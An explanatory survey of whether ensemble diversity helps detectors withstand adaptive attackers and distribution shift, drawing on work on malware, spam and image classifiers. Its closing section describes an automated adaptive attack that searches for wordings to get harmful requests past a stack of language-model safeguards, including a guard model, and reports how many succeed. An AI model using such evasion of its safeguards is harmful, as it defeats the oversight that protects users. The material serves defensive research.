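# Ensemble diversity as a defence against adaptive adversaries and distribution shift

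## Detectors, changing tactics and what recovery means

Ensemble diversity is the degree to which the models in a combined system err on different inputs. Operators of systems that screen for fraud, malware, spam or unsafe output often run several models together because one may catch what another misses. These systems lose accuracy after deployment, either because attackers change their tactics or because the data shift on their own. Researchers disagree about how far diversity helps a system recover that accuracy.

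### From scores to a decision

A detector is a model that labels an input as harmful or legitimate. Stamp, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *On Ensemble Learning*, describe the usual construction for malware. Software first reduces a file to a list of features, such as the relative frequency of each machine instruction in it. A scoring function turns the features into a number, and a threshold turns the number into a label. An ensemble is a set of such models, called its members, together with a rule F that produces one decision from all the scores:

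F(S₁(x), S₂(x), …, Sₙ(x)) = 0 or 1

Here x is the input, S₁(x) is the first member's score for it, and 1 stands for harmful.

The choice of F can change whether an email is blocked. Suppose three members score an email 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Averaging gives about 0.57 and blocks the email, because the one high score outweighs the two lower ones. A majority vote lets it through, since only one score crosses the threshold. Raising the alarm if any member does, which is equivalent to taking the maximum score, blocks it. Picking one member at random for each input blocks this email one time in three. F can also be a trained model or a weighted vote. In ensembles built for changing data, the weights usually follow each member's past performance, as Žliobaitė noted in *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010).

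Under the any-alarm rule, adding a member can increase both the number of harmful inputs caught and the number of false alarms, but cannot reduce either. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) compared this rule with majority voting on 1,599 malware samples, which they collected with decoy machines and submitted to 32 antivirus engines. No engine caught every sample, so a combination could improve detection. But every file was malicious, so the comparison could not measure false alarms. *Waste not*, an analysis of malware detectors built from recurrent neural networks, also included legitimate software, so its results cover both effects. Combining up to ten networks increased the share of malware caught by 0.28 when a single alarm was enough. Requiring all the networks to agree before flagging a file increased the share of legitimate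 software correctly passed by 0.14.

Choosing one member at random, instead of pooling the members' outputs, is meant to make the system hard for an attacker to study. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a simple algorithm that builds several classifiers, draws a random number for each incoming program, and uses the classifier with that number. Security researchers use the term "moving target defence" for a defence whose configuration keeps changing. *StratDef* (2022) applies the idea to malware detection and counts moving target defences as a kind of ensemble.

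### Where the differences between members come from

Members can differ in their training data. The standard method, bagging, draws a different random sample for each member. For data that change over time, Žliobaitė describes splitting the history into consecutive blocks and training one member on each, usually in the hope that at least one member will fit each distinct state of the world.

They can also use different input features. For example, one spam detector might use the text of a message and another the sending address. The hardware-based malware detectors just mentioned differ in this way, since each classifier uses its own set of processor event counts.

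The models in an ensemble can also use different algorithms, such as a decision tree and a support vector machine (a model that separates two classes with the widest possible margin). *The Heterogeneous Ensembles of Standard Classification Algorithms (HESCA)* (2017) calls such ensembles heterogeneous and notes that most research has gone into homogeneous ones, which vary the data or the training scheme around a single algorithm. Training the same neural network from different random starting weights also produces some diversity, according to the review *Ensemble deep learning* (2021), although training many large networks takes a lot of computation.

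Ensemble members that are built differently can still make the same errors. The 32 antivirus engines were separate products, yet Bishop and colleagues found that the hardest samples still went undetected in at least half the checks, even with only the ten best engines.

### Drift without an author, and drift with one

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data that arrive in use. When it unfolds over time in a stream of cases, the usual name is concept drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define it as a change in the joint distribution of features X and label y between time t and a later time t + w:

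P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y)

The change may be sudden, as when a pandemic alters what people buy, or gradual. Sometimes an old pattern comes back, as holiday spending does. Much of this change is not malicious. For example, when honest customers move to a new mobile wallet, their payments stop resembling the training data.

Researchers often distinguish "real" drift, where the relation P(y|X) between features and label changes, from "virtual" drift, where only the distribution of inputs P(X) changes. Khan and Sadaoui classify fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. That seems doubtful, because if fraudsters adopt a payment pattern that used to be innocent, the same features now point to a different label. Žliobaitė sets the distinction aside as inessential in practice.

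A more useful line for present purposes runs between drift in general and adversarial drift, which an attacker causes by evading the deployed model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give it three marks:

- Only the harmful class changes. Legitimate traffic stays as it was.
- The change depends on the deployed model, because the attacker studies that model before acting.
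- The attacker aims to make the model fail, and to do so without setting off the alarms that watch for drift.

Because attacks depend on the deployed model, the defender's choice of model partly determines which attacks will follow. For example, a filter that relies on certain words invites attacks that avoid them. This dependence also complicates research, because a recorded dataset contains attacks on whatever system was running at the time. Those attacks provide little evidence of how an attacker would respond to a new system. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore simulate the attacker while holding the legitimate class fixed. In real payment systems, however, honest customers and thieves change their habits at the same time.

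### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but it matters a good deal whether they can send it queries. An attacker who can't send queries has to build the attack against a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Each query gives the attacker an answer to a test input, often just accept or reject. A spammer can get these answers by opening an account with the mail provider and checking which messages arrive.

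In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. NIST includes adaptive attacks in this category, meaning attacks in which the attacker also knows what defences are in place and designs around them. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box attacks serve as a worst-case test. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker might know the model's architecture but not its learned parameters, or might know which features it uses and have access to similar data.

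In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) caution against relying on attackers to stay at the ignorant end of this range. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defender should assume the adversary knows the system.

### One turn of the attack cycle

An attacker can carry out a complete attack using only accept-or-reject answers. The simulated attacker in Sethi and Kantardzic first probes the deployed detector by taking one input that it knows the detector accepts and submitting variations at growing distances from it. The variations that pass become anchor points. The attacker then trains its own ensemble on the answers so far and discards as doubtful any anchor points on which the members disagree.

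After probing, the attacker generates new inputs in bulk by mixing pairs of anchor points and adding small random changes, then sends them as the attack. In the basic experiment, on streams of 20,000 cases, probing began at case 1,000 and the attack at case 10,000. Accuracy barely changed during probing, because the attacker blended its probes into older harmful traffic at a rate of 5%. Accuracy dropped sharply once the attack started.

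A person or an automated detector must first notice the fall in accuracy, either from a rising error rate on labelled cases or from a change in the unlabelled inputs. Analysts then label a batch of recent cases, which confirms the attack and provides data for retraining. After retraining, the old attack stops working. The attacker infers this from the rejections and begins to probe the new model.

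Sethi and Kantardzic ran this cycle five times in a row on four datasets, which included phishing websites and mouse movements that separate humans from bots. A detector that nobody updated averaged between 51% and 55% accuracy, little better than guessing, since half the cases were harmful. A detector that immediately received the correct label for every case averaged about 95% or more. No operator gets every label immediately, but the gap indicates how much accuracy there is to recover.

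### Reading a recovery curve

In a hypothetical example, a detector classifies 95% of cases correctly, and half of all cases are harmful. When an attack starts, accuracy immediately falls to 60%. The operator notices after 500 cases and begins labelling and retraining. Accuracy then rises in a straight line, reaches 90% at 1,500 cases after the start of the attack, and stays there.

| Measure | Value on the invented curve |
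|---|---|
| First fall | 35 percentage points |
| Detection delay | 500 cases |
| Recovery time | 1,500 cases, of which 1,000 follow detection |
| Remaining loss | 5 percentage points |

These quantities can change independently, and they do different amounts of harm. Compared with a detector that had stayed at 95%, this one makes 175 extra errors before anyone notices the attack and another 200 during the recovery. The remaining loss is small compared with the initial drop, but it adds 50 errors per thousand cases for as long as it lasts, so after another 7,500 cases it has caused as many extra errors as the two earlier phases combined. The labels needed are a separate cost, which the curve does not show.

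Whether this detector has recovered depends on which published definition is used. Haug (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, measures the time until performance returns to its pre-drift average, which this detector never reaches. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) counts the cases needed to regain a chosen share of the best accuracy the system reaches after its low point. With the share set at 80%, the threshold is 72% accuracy, and the detector reaches it after only 900 cases. The weakness of this measure is that the threshold depends on the system's own later performance, so a detector that recovers poorly has a lower threshold to meet.

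In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier offer a better reference point. They train the same learning method on a stream that contains only the new kind of data, and the resulting performance curve gives a ceiling for what the method could achieve after the change. The recovery phase ends when performance on the changing stream reaches 95% of that curve. If the ceiling in the invented example were 94%, recovery would end shortly before case 1,500. One point of the remaining loss would then come from the new cases being harder, and four from the detector not having fully adapted. More retraining might win back those four points but not the one caused by harder cases, which an attacker may be able to enlarge. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that if harmful inputs come to match legitimate ones on every feature the detector uses, retraining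 on those features fails and the defender has to find new ones.

Accuracy can understate the damage an attack does, especially when harmful cases are rare. In the invented example, half the traffic is harmful and the attack changes only that half, so a fall in accuracy from 95% to 60% means that the share of harmful cases caught drops from 95% to 25%. If harmful cases made up 1% of traffic, the same drop in the share caught would lower overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Studies of fraud and other rare events therefore tend to report measures such as F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

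Actual delays depend on what the operator can observe. *NOMAD* (2025), a system that chooses which model to run on each event, started from a wrong estimate of the mix of traffic in a network intrusion dataset. Its drift alarm went off within 150 to 250 events, and performance settled 200 to 500 events later. But that alarm monitors processing cost, which the operator can see immediately, and no attacker was trying to avoid triggering it. By contrast, Haug notes that a fraudulent transaction may go unrecognised for days or weeks, and until then an alarm based on error rates cannot count it as an error.

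Sethi and colleagues divide research on secure detectors into work that tries to delay a successful attack and work that tries to shorten the time until the system is repaired. Opinion on diversity is divided in much the same way. One view is that a mixed set of detectors is harder to defeat because an input that evades one member will often be caught by another. A second is that an informed attacker can undo most of this benefit by targeting the whole ensemble. A third is that diversity helps most after the attack has begun, when disagreement between members, including any that the attacker cannot probe, can reveal the attack and help the defender retrain.

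## The view that a mixed set of detectors is harder to defeat

Supporters of mixed detectors often begin with voting. Suppose that three detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and that whether one misses an attack has no bearing on whether the others do. A majority vote then misses an attack only if at least two of the detectors miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The 0.027 is the chance that exactly two detectors miss, which can happen in three ways, and the 0.001 is the chance that all three miss. Voting therefore cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five such detectors would cut it to about 0.9%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a majority vote can reduce both kinds of error at once, which the any-alarm rule cannot.

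The result depends entirely on the detectors' misses being independent. Three copies of one detector would still miss 10%. If 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three detectors share, and the other misses remain independent, the majority vote misses about 5.8%, even though each detector still misses 10% overall. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports that averaging N networks with uncorrelated errors divides the average error by N, while averaging N duplicates does not reduce it. The paper calls complete independence unrealistic for networks trained on the same task, but argues that an input altered to fool one network seldom fools the others in the same way.

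An attacker has every reason to look for a shared weakness, so supporters also need an argument for why exploiting one is hard.

### Making the attacker change more features

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) made one such argument about spam filtering in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*. They defined a classifier's "hardness of evasion" as the smallest number of features an attacker must change to get past it, averaged over attacks. They compared a single linear classifier with an ensemble that uses the same yes-or-no tests. The single classifier adds up the points from all the tests and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The ensemble divides the tests among several linear classifiers and raises the alarm if any of them does.

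For example, suppose an email triggers six tests worth one point each. If a single classifier flags any email that reaches a threshold of five points, the spammer needs to avoid two tests. Now divide the six tests equally among three members, each with a threshold of two. All three flag the email, and to get past all of them the spammer has to avoid one test in each, or three in total.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that adds up test scores, using a public collection of about 75,000 emails. Evading the single classifier took 1.37 changes on average, compared with 3.01 for three members and 3.25 for ten. But each member used fewer tests and was less accurate, so the share of spam missed before any attack rose from 3.6% with the single classifier to 5.2% with three members and 5.7% with ten. Going from three members to ten made evasion only slightly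 harder and raised false alarms from 0.6% to 1.0%. The measure also counts easy and hard changes equally, and three changes may not be much work for a spammer.

In a later paper, *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) were cautious about the general claim that an attacker has to evade several classifiers to beat an ensemble. They knew of no clear theoretical or empirical support for it, and cited evidence that an impostor could fool a system combining several biometric traits by faking just one. They tested a different explanation, proposed by Kolcz and Teo, that a classifier is harder to evade when it spreads its weight evenly over many features.

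Imagine a spam email with five suspicious words whose weights add up to 10, and a filter that blocks any total of 5 or more. If the weights are 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the spammer can get through by disguising only the word with weight 6. If all five weights are 2, the spammer has to disguise three words.

Training an ensemble can, as a side effect, spread weight more evenly across features. The random subspace method trains each member on a random selection of features. Members that lack a strong feature have to rely on weaker ones, so averaging the members' weights gives the weaker features more influence. Bagging may do something similar by varying the training examples. The average of several linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier, so the finished filter runs as fast as a single one. The attacker therefore faces one set of weights, and any extra difficulty comes from the values of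 those weights, not from having several members to evade.

The experiments mostly supported this explanation. Evenness of weights was scored from 0, where one feature has all the weight, to 1, where all weights are equal. A support vector machine trained on SpamAssassin's tests scored 0.15, while a random subspace ensemble of twenty members, each using 30% of the tests, scored 0.43. Random subspace ensembles with more even weights generally withstood attack better. SpamAssassin's developers already adjusted the learned weights by hand because they did not trust them under attack, and the adjusted weights scored 0.60. Some random subspace ensembles matched or beat these hand-set weights against strong attacks. However, when a support vector machine classified emails by their words, the random subspace method helped only against an attacker who did not know which words mattered. It gave no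 extra protection against an attacker who knew the weights, even when it made them slightly more even. Bagging helped against both attackers, but it made little difference on SpamAssassin.

The attacker's knowledge mattered much more than the choice between one classifier and several. For filters using logistic regression, another linear method, an attacker who knew the weights could cause a given loss of performance by changing fewer than 20 words. An attacker who knew them only roughly had to change more than 60, and one who didn't know them at all had to change more than 400.

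### Keeping an attack from transferring between members

Research on image classifiers has produced a second argument, based on transfer. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to misclassify it. Attackers often find these changes using the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the model's error fastest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) argues that an input that fools several members must lie in a region where they all fail, and that this region tends to be smaller when their gradients point in different directions. It proposes penalising members during training for having aligned gradients.

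Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, instead trained members to disagree about the wrong answers. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training, lets all members favour the true class but encourages them to rank different wrong classes second. They avoided diversifying the members' errors directly because modern networks are individually accurate, and forcing them to err on different inputs would reduce that accuracy.

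To measure this, take each member's predicted probabilities for an image, remove the one for the true class, and scale the remaining list of numbers so that it forms a vector of length one. If M is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, the diversity is

D = det(MᵀM)

This determinant equals the squared volume that the vectors span, which for two members is the squared area of a parallelogram. If both members assign all their remaining probability to "cat" for a picture of a dog, the vectors coincide and D is 0. If one assigns all of it to "cat" and the other assigns all of it to "frog", the vectors are at right angles and D is 1, its maximum. If one assigns all of it to "cat" and the other splits it equally between "cat" and "frog", D is 0.5.

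Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

−Σₖ log Fₖ(y) − α·H(F̄) − β·log D

Here Fₖ(y) is the probability that member k gives to the true class y, F̄ is the average of the members' predictions, and α and β are weights that the designer chooses.

- −Σₖ log Fₖ(y) is the usual training loss, added up over the members. It falls as each member becomes more confident in the true class.
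- α·H(F̄) rewards a high entropy in the average prediction, where H(F̄) = −Σᵢ F̄(i) log F̄(i). Entropy rises as the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes, so this term keeps some probability on the wrong ones.
- β·log D rewards members for putting that remaining probability on different wrong classes.

Pang and colleagues proved that, without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the best solution. D depends only on how a member divides its wrong-class probability, not on the total, so the usual loss pushes that total to zero. With both terms, if the wrong classes divide evenly among the members, the best solution gives each member a separate set of wrong classes. For instance, three networks classifying a dog among ten classes could each give 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 to each of three wrong classes, with no wrong class shared between networks.

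This measure doesn't work for a detector that only labels inputs as harmful or legitimate. Such a detector has only one wrong class for each input, so every member's vector is the same single number and D is always zero. The gains below therefore concern classifiers with many labels.

The tests ran ensembles of three small networks on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). In the results below, the attacker knew the whole system and used projected gradient descent (PGD), taking ten small steps guided by the gradient. The limit is the most that the attacker could change any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack.

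| Images and limit | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 50.7% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| MNIST, 0.15 | 6.3% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.005 | 26.6% | not reported | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.01 | 11.7% | not reported | 18.3% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than doubled at the smaller limit. Each member on its own became less accurate, but the ensemble's error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%. Training took about 10% longer. Pang and colleagues also found that attacks built against one member transferred less often to the others.

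The entropy term produced most of the CIFAR-10 gain, about 20 of the 25 points at the smaller limit. Pang and colleagues note that this term also raises diversity, because it leaves members free to choose different wrong classes, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the two effects. The gain was also smaller when the members had already trained on adversarial examples, a standard defence called adversarial training, with ADP raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32.8% to 36.2% at the larger limit. Pang and colleagues reported these results in 2019, and stronger attacks later reduced the robust accuracy of plain ADP to almost nothing.

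### Combining many weak defences

ADP trains a few members together, whereas *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) combines many members trained separately. Each member, called a weak defence, first transforms the image, for example by rotating, shifting, compressing or removing noise from it, and then classifies the result with a model trained on images transformed in the same way. The transformation may disrupt the attacker's changes, and a change that survives rotation may not survive compression. The researchers built 72 weak defences for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, and combined them by majority vote, by averaging or by choosing one at random.

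Meng and colleagues studied the effect of size by building CIFAR-100 ensembles of 2 to 14 randomly chosen members, with five ensembles of each size. Under one strong attack, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as members were added. Their diversity score rose too, but it subtracts the number of inputs that every member classifies correctly, and adding a member can't increase that number. Comparing different kinds of ensemble gives better evidence about diversity itself. On CIFAR-100, ensembles with mixed transformations made considerably fewer errors than those that used only rotations or only shifts.

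The benefit depended on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge | Attack | Result on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | Built against the original, undefended model | In one test, a 34.6% error rate with averaging, against 50.4% for a model with adversarial training |
| Black box | Built against a substitute model trained on 1,000 to 5,000 of the system's answers | About a quarter fewer attacks transferred, on average |
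| Black box | Up to 5,000 queries to find the smallest change that works | Successful changes were at least 36% larger on average, and up to about 16 times as large |
| White box | Fools the members one after another | 7.4% of attacks succeeded at the smallest distortion limit and 71.8% at the largest |

The average for transferred attacks somewhat overstates how well the defence worked against effective attacks. At a distortion where 72% of attacks transferred to the undefended model, 60% still transferred to the ensemble, a reduction of only a sixth. In separate tests where the attacker knew some of the ensemble's members, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew a larger share of them.

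Meng and colleagues emphasise that the white-box attack is slow and heavily distorts the image. At the largest distortion limit, each attack took 34 seconds to build, 170 times as long as one against the undefended model. A person or a separate detector would probably notice the distortion, and on MNIST such a detector caught 89.8% of the white-box attacks. But 34 seconds is not much for an attacker who needs only one working input. Visible distortion also matters less outside images, since altered malware has to keep working but doesn't have to look like the original file.

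### What diversity contributes under attack

The experiments so far use different measures of diversity, and none of them shows how much diversity should reduce an ensemble's loss. Without an attacker, an exact answer exists for squared error. If f̄ is the average of m members' outputs and y is the correct value, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fⱼ − y)² − average of (fⱼ − f̄)²

For example, if the correct value is 1 and two members output 0.6 and 1.2, their average is 0.9 and its squared error is 0.01. The members' squared errors average 0.10, and the difference of 0.09 comes from their disagreement.

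An attacker makes diversity harder to measure, because the input change that most damages one member may not be the one that most damages another member or the ensemble. In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) define diversity under attack as the members' average worst-case loss minus the ensemble's worst-case loss. They prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two networks, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. The proof converts a logic puzzle into a pair of networks whose diversity reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution.

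Guo and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats each network as linear for small changes to the input. If the attacker can change the input by at most ε, a member's worst-case loss becomes

(|fⱼ − y| + ε‖∇fⱼ‖)²

The gradient ∇fⱼ gives the direction in which the input most affects the member's output, and its length ‖∇fⱼ‖ gives the strength of that effect. The attacker can therefore add up to ε‖∇fⱼ‖ to the member's existing error. Expanding the square for the members and for the ensemble gives

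ensemble loss under attack = average member loss under attack − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity

The three kinds of diversity are:

- **Prediction diversity** is the average of (fⱼ − f̄)², the same disagreement term as in the case without an attacker.
- **Gradient diversity** is ε² times the average of ‖∇fⱼ‖² − ‖∇f̄‖². It is large when the members' gradients partly cancel. If two gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, their average has a length of about 0.71, so the attacker can move the ensemble's output about 29% less than either member's.
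- **Cross diversity** is 2ε times the average of ‖∇fⱼ‖·|fⱼ − y| − ‖∇f̄‖·|f̄ − y|. It compares how error and sensitivity combine in the members with how they combine in the ensemble. Averaging helps here if it reduces the product of the two.

Prediction diversity matters most when the attacker can make only tiny changes, and the other two matter more as ε grows. The right measure of a gradient's length depends on the limit placed on the attacker. If the limit is on the total change, the attacker does best to change only the most influential feature, so the relevant length is the gradient's largest entry. For a linear spam filter, that entry is the largest weight, so the earlier argument for spreading weight evenly fits the same formula.

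The decomposition also shows why the angle between gradients is an incomplete measure. Guo and colleagues constructed two pairs of models with the same angle between their gradients and the same average member loss, but the ensemble losses under attack were 8 and about 7.2. A change in training that increases diversity may also make the individual members worse, so the ensemble loss falls only if the average member loss rises by less than the diversity does.

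Their training method, AdvEOAP, applies the idea behind ADP to adversarial examples. At each step it builds an adversarial example against every member and trains the members on these examples. Like ADP, it also rewards members for spreading their wrong-class probability over different classes, but it measures this on the adversarial examples instead of the original images. If an attack fools several members, they should choose different wrong answers, so the true class should still have the highest average probability.

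On CIFAR-10, with eight networks and a limit of 0.03 on the change to each pixel, AdvEOAP kept 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. ADP combined with adversarial training kept 42.2%, and plain ADP kept 0.0%. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble* (2023) had reported gains of up to 17% from iGAT, an addition to existing ensemble defences, but ADP with iGAT kept only 12.1% in this test. AdvEOAP's lead over adversarially trained ADP was smaller on MNIST (94.1% against 92.9%) and on a collection of clothing images (80.5% against 77.7%).

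Deliberately added diversity explains little of AdvEOAP's lead. Under a strong version of PGD on CIFAR-10, AdvEOAP scored 52.0% with its diversity reward and 50.8% without it. Adversarially trained ADP scored 44.2% under the same attack, so AdvEOAP was well ahead even without the reward. On MNIST, the reward raised robust accuracy from 93.5% to 94.9%.

That comparison leaves out any diversity the eight networks had without the reward. In a simpler experiment, Guo and colleagues combined up to twelve small networks, each trained independently on two classes of images. The ensemble's loss under attack kept falling as they added networks, while the average member's loss barely changed.

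## The view that an informed attacker undoes most of the benefit

Voting protects a system when its members rarely err on the same input, but an attacker can choose the input. In the earlier example, three independent detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will all miss the same attack one time in a thousand, which is good protection against attacks drawn at random. But an attacker who finds an attack that all three miss can keep sending it, and an unchanged system will miss it every time.

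Critics of ensemble defences focus on where the members' errors overlap, because an attacker needs only one input that they can produce and that enough members get wrong. How many is enough depends on how the members' outputs are combined. In an ensemble of five, the attacker must fool three members under a majority vote, or all five if any one member can flag the input. Against an informed attacker, diversity helps only if it eliminates such inputs, puts them beyond what the attacker can produce, or makes them too hard to find.

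### The cost of fooling several members at once

A simple linear case shows how this cost depends on diversity. Suppose that k linear members must all change their answer. Member i has a gradient gᵢ, scaled to length one, and its answer flips once the attacker has moved its score by a margin m. If the attacker changes the input by δ, the score moves by the dot product gᵢ·δ, which is largest when δ points along the gradient. Fooling one member alone therefore takes a change of length m. Fooling all k takes a change that satisfies

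gᵢ·δ ≥ m for every i

Adding up these k conditions gives

(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)·δ ≥ km

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so δ must be at least as long as km divided by the length of the summed gradients. Let c be the cosine of the angle between any two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The summed gradients then have length √(k + k(k−1)c), and the smallest change that fools all k members has length

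m√(k / (1 + (k−1)c))

For five members with gradients at right angles, this comes to 2.24m, so the attacker needs a perturbation a little over twice as long as for one member. If c is 0.44, the figure drops to about 1.35m. Adding more members then helps very little, because the length cannot exceed m/√c, or about 1.51m, for an ensemble of any size.

Opposed gradients would protect the system much better. At c = −0.2, fooling five members takes a change of 5m. At c = −0.25, the lowest value that five gradients can share, they cancel out and no change can fool all five. But detectors trained to recognise the same attacks are unlikely to have such gradients, since a change that makes an input look harmless to one will often do the same for the others.

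This calculation is only an illustration. Deep networks have gradients that change as the input moves, and their margins differ. Many experiments also limit the change to each pixel rather than its total length. Diminishing returns still appear in practice. Attacks on *AdROD* (2026), an ensemble defence for object detection in self-driving cars, succeeded less often as the ensemble grew, but the gains tailed off beyond ten members.

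### Re-evaluations by informed attackers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They gave the attacker white-box knowledge and looked for the smallest change to an image that would defeat the defence, with no upper limit on its size. They measured the size as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

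They tested three combinations. Feature squeezing compares a network's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it, and flags the image as adversarial if the predictions differ too much. The ensemble of specialists has one network that classifies all ten digits and twenty that each classify only some of them. The third combines three separately designed detectors and flags an image if any of them does.

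| Defence | Images | Average change needed, no defence | Average change needed, combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Ensemble of specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists worked for every image tested. The combined defences increased the change an attacker had to make to an image, in one case more than threefold, but He and colleagues judged the changes still too small to matter. Combining defences also added little to what the best component achieved alone. On MNIST, one of the two kinds of squeezing required an average change of 3.86 by itself.

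The specialists provide a check on the linear case. Of the 21 networks, 11 had been trained to recognise the target digit, and the attacker wanted all 11 to vote for it. If those 11 were linear, with equal margins and gradients at right angles, the perturbation needed would grow by a factor of 3.3, but the measured factor was only 1.8. The networks therefore seem to have shared much of their weakness, although they had learned different sets of digits.

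The three detectors' weaknesses also overlapped, but unevenly. Attacks built against either of the first two fooled the third more than 90% of the time, while attacks built against the third fooled each of the others about 20% of the time. A defender who already ran the first two would have gained little from adding the third.

Later re-evaluations set a limit on how much the attacker could change the input and measured robust accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defences they examined. Three were ensembles: ADP, which trains members to differ in the probabilities they assign to wrong answers; an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each network learns a different split of the classes into two groups; and EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers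 with different precision.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a newer design that combines predictions from several layers of one network, using copies of the image at several resolutions. The attacker had white-box knowledge in all these tests.

| Defence | Images and limit per pixel | Robust accuracy in the original kind of test | After re-evaluation |
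|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| EMPIR | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.5%, at a looser limit of 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100, 0.031 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The earlier tests greatly overestimated robustness, mainly because their attacks failed for unrelated reasons. The attacks on ADP stopped before finding the most damaging changes to the input. The code-based ensemble and the multi-resolution design suffered from gradient masking, which means that the gradient doesn't point towards nearby adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradient therefore miss these examples, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

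Some of the original results already looked suspicious. The code-based ensemble had kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a plain grey square. At a limit of 0.02, ADP had scored higher than a network with adversarial training, 30.4% to 27.8%, which Tramèr and colleagues considered unlikely.

An earlier version of the study by Zhang and colleagues contained a bug that let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack still removed most of the robust accuracy, but the study used only 100 test images, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

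These results refute the claims made for particular ensembles but don't prove that every ensemble must fail. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they tested may improve robustness. But the results do show that a high score against standard attacks is weak evidence that diversity helps, because an attack designed for the specific ensemble may remove nearly all of the benefit.

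### A stack of safeguards around a language model

Image classifiers are an artificial case, since few real attackers need to change a photograph invisibly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tests a setup closer to screening systems, in which a language model had seven safeguards and any one of them could stop an attack. One was a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers. The other six included filters for unusual text, classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, and an instruction encouraging that model to refuse.

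Alotaibi and Ahmed simulated an attacker who knew the defences and searched automatically for wordings that would get past them. They ran the search three times on each of 100 harmful requests. Without any safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded.

They first attacked each safeguard separately and predicted that a request would get through the whole stack only if it had got through every safeguard. Then they attacked the assembled stack:

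| Stack | Best single safeguard | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |

Without the guard model, stacking six safeguards cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded by 7 percentage points compared with the best safeguard alone, less than the 17 points predicted from the separate tests. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. With the guard model included, the stack's result was too close to the guard model's own to show any benefit from the other six.

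The prediction may have been too optimistic partly because the search involves chance. A search sometimes fails on a request where another attempt would succeed, and a request counted as safe if any one of the six separate searches failed. Even so, an operator who relied on the separate tests would have overestimated how well the stack resists attack.

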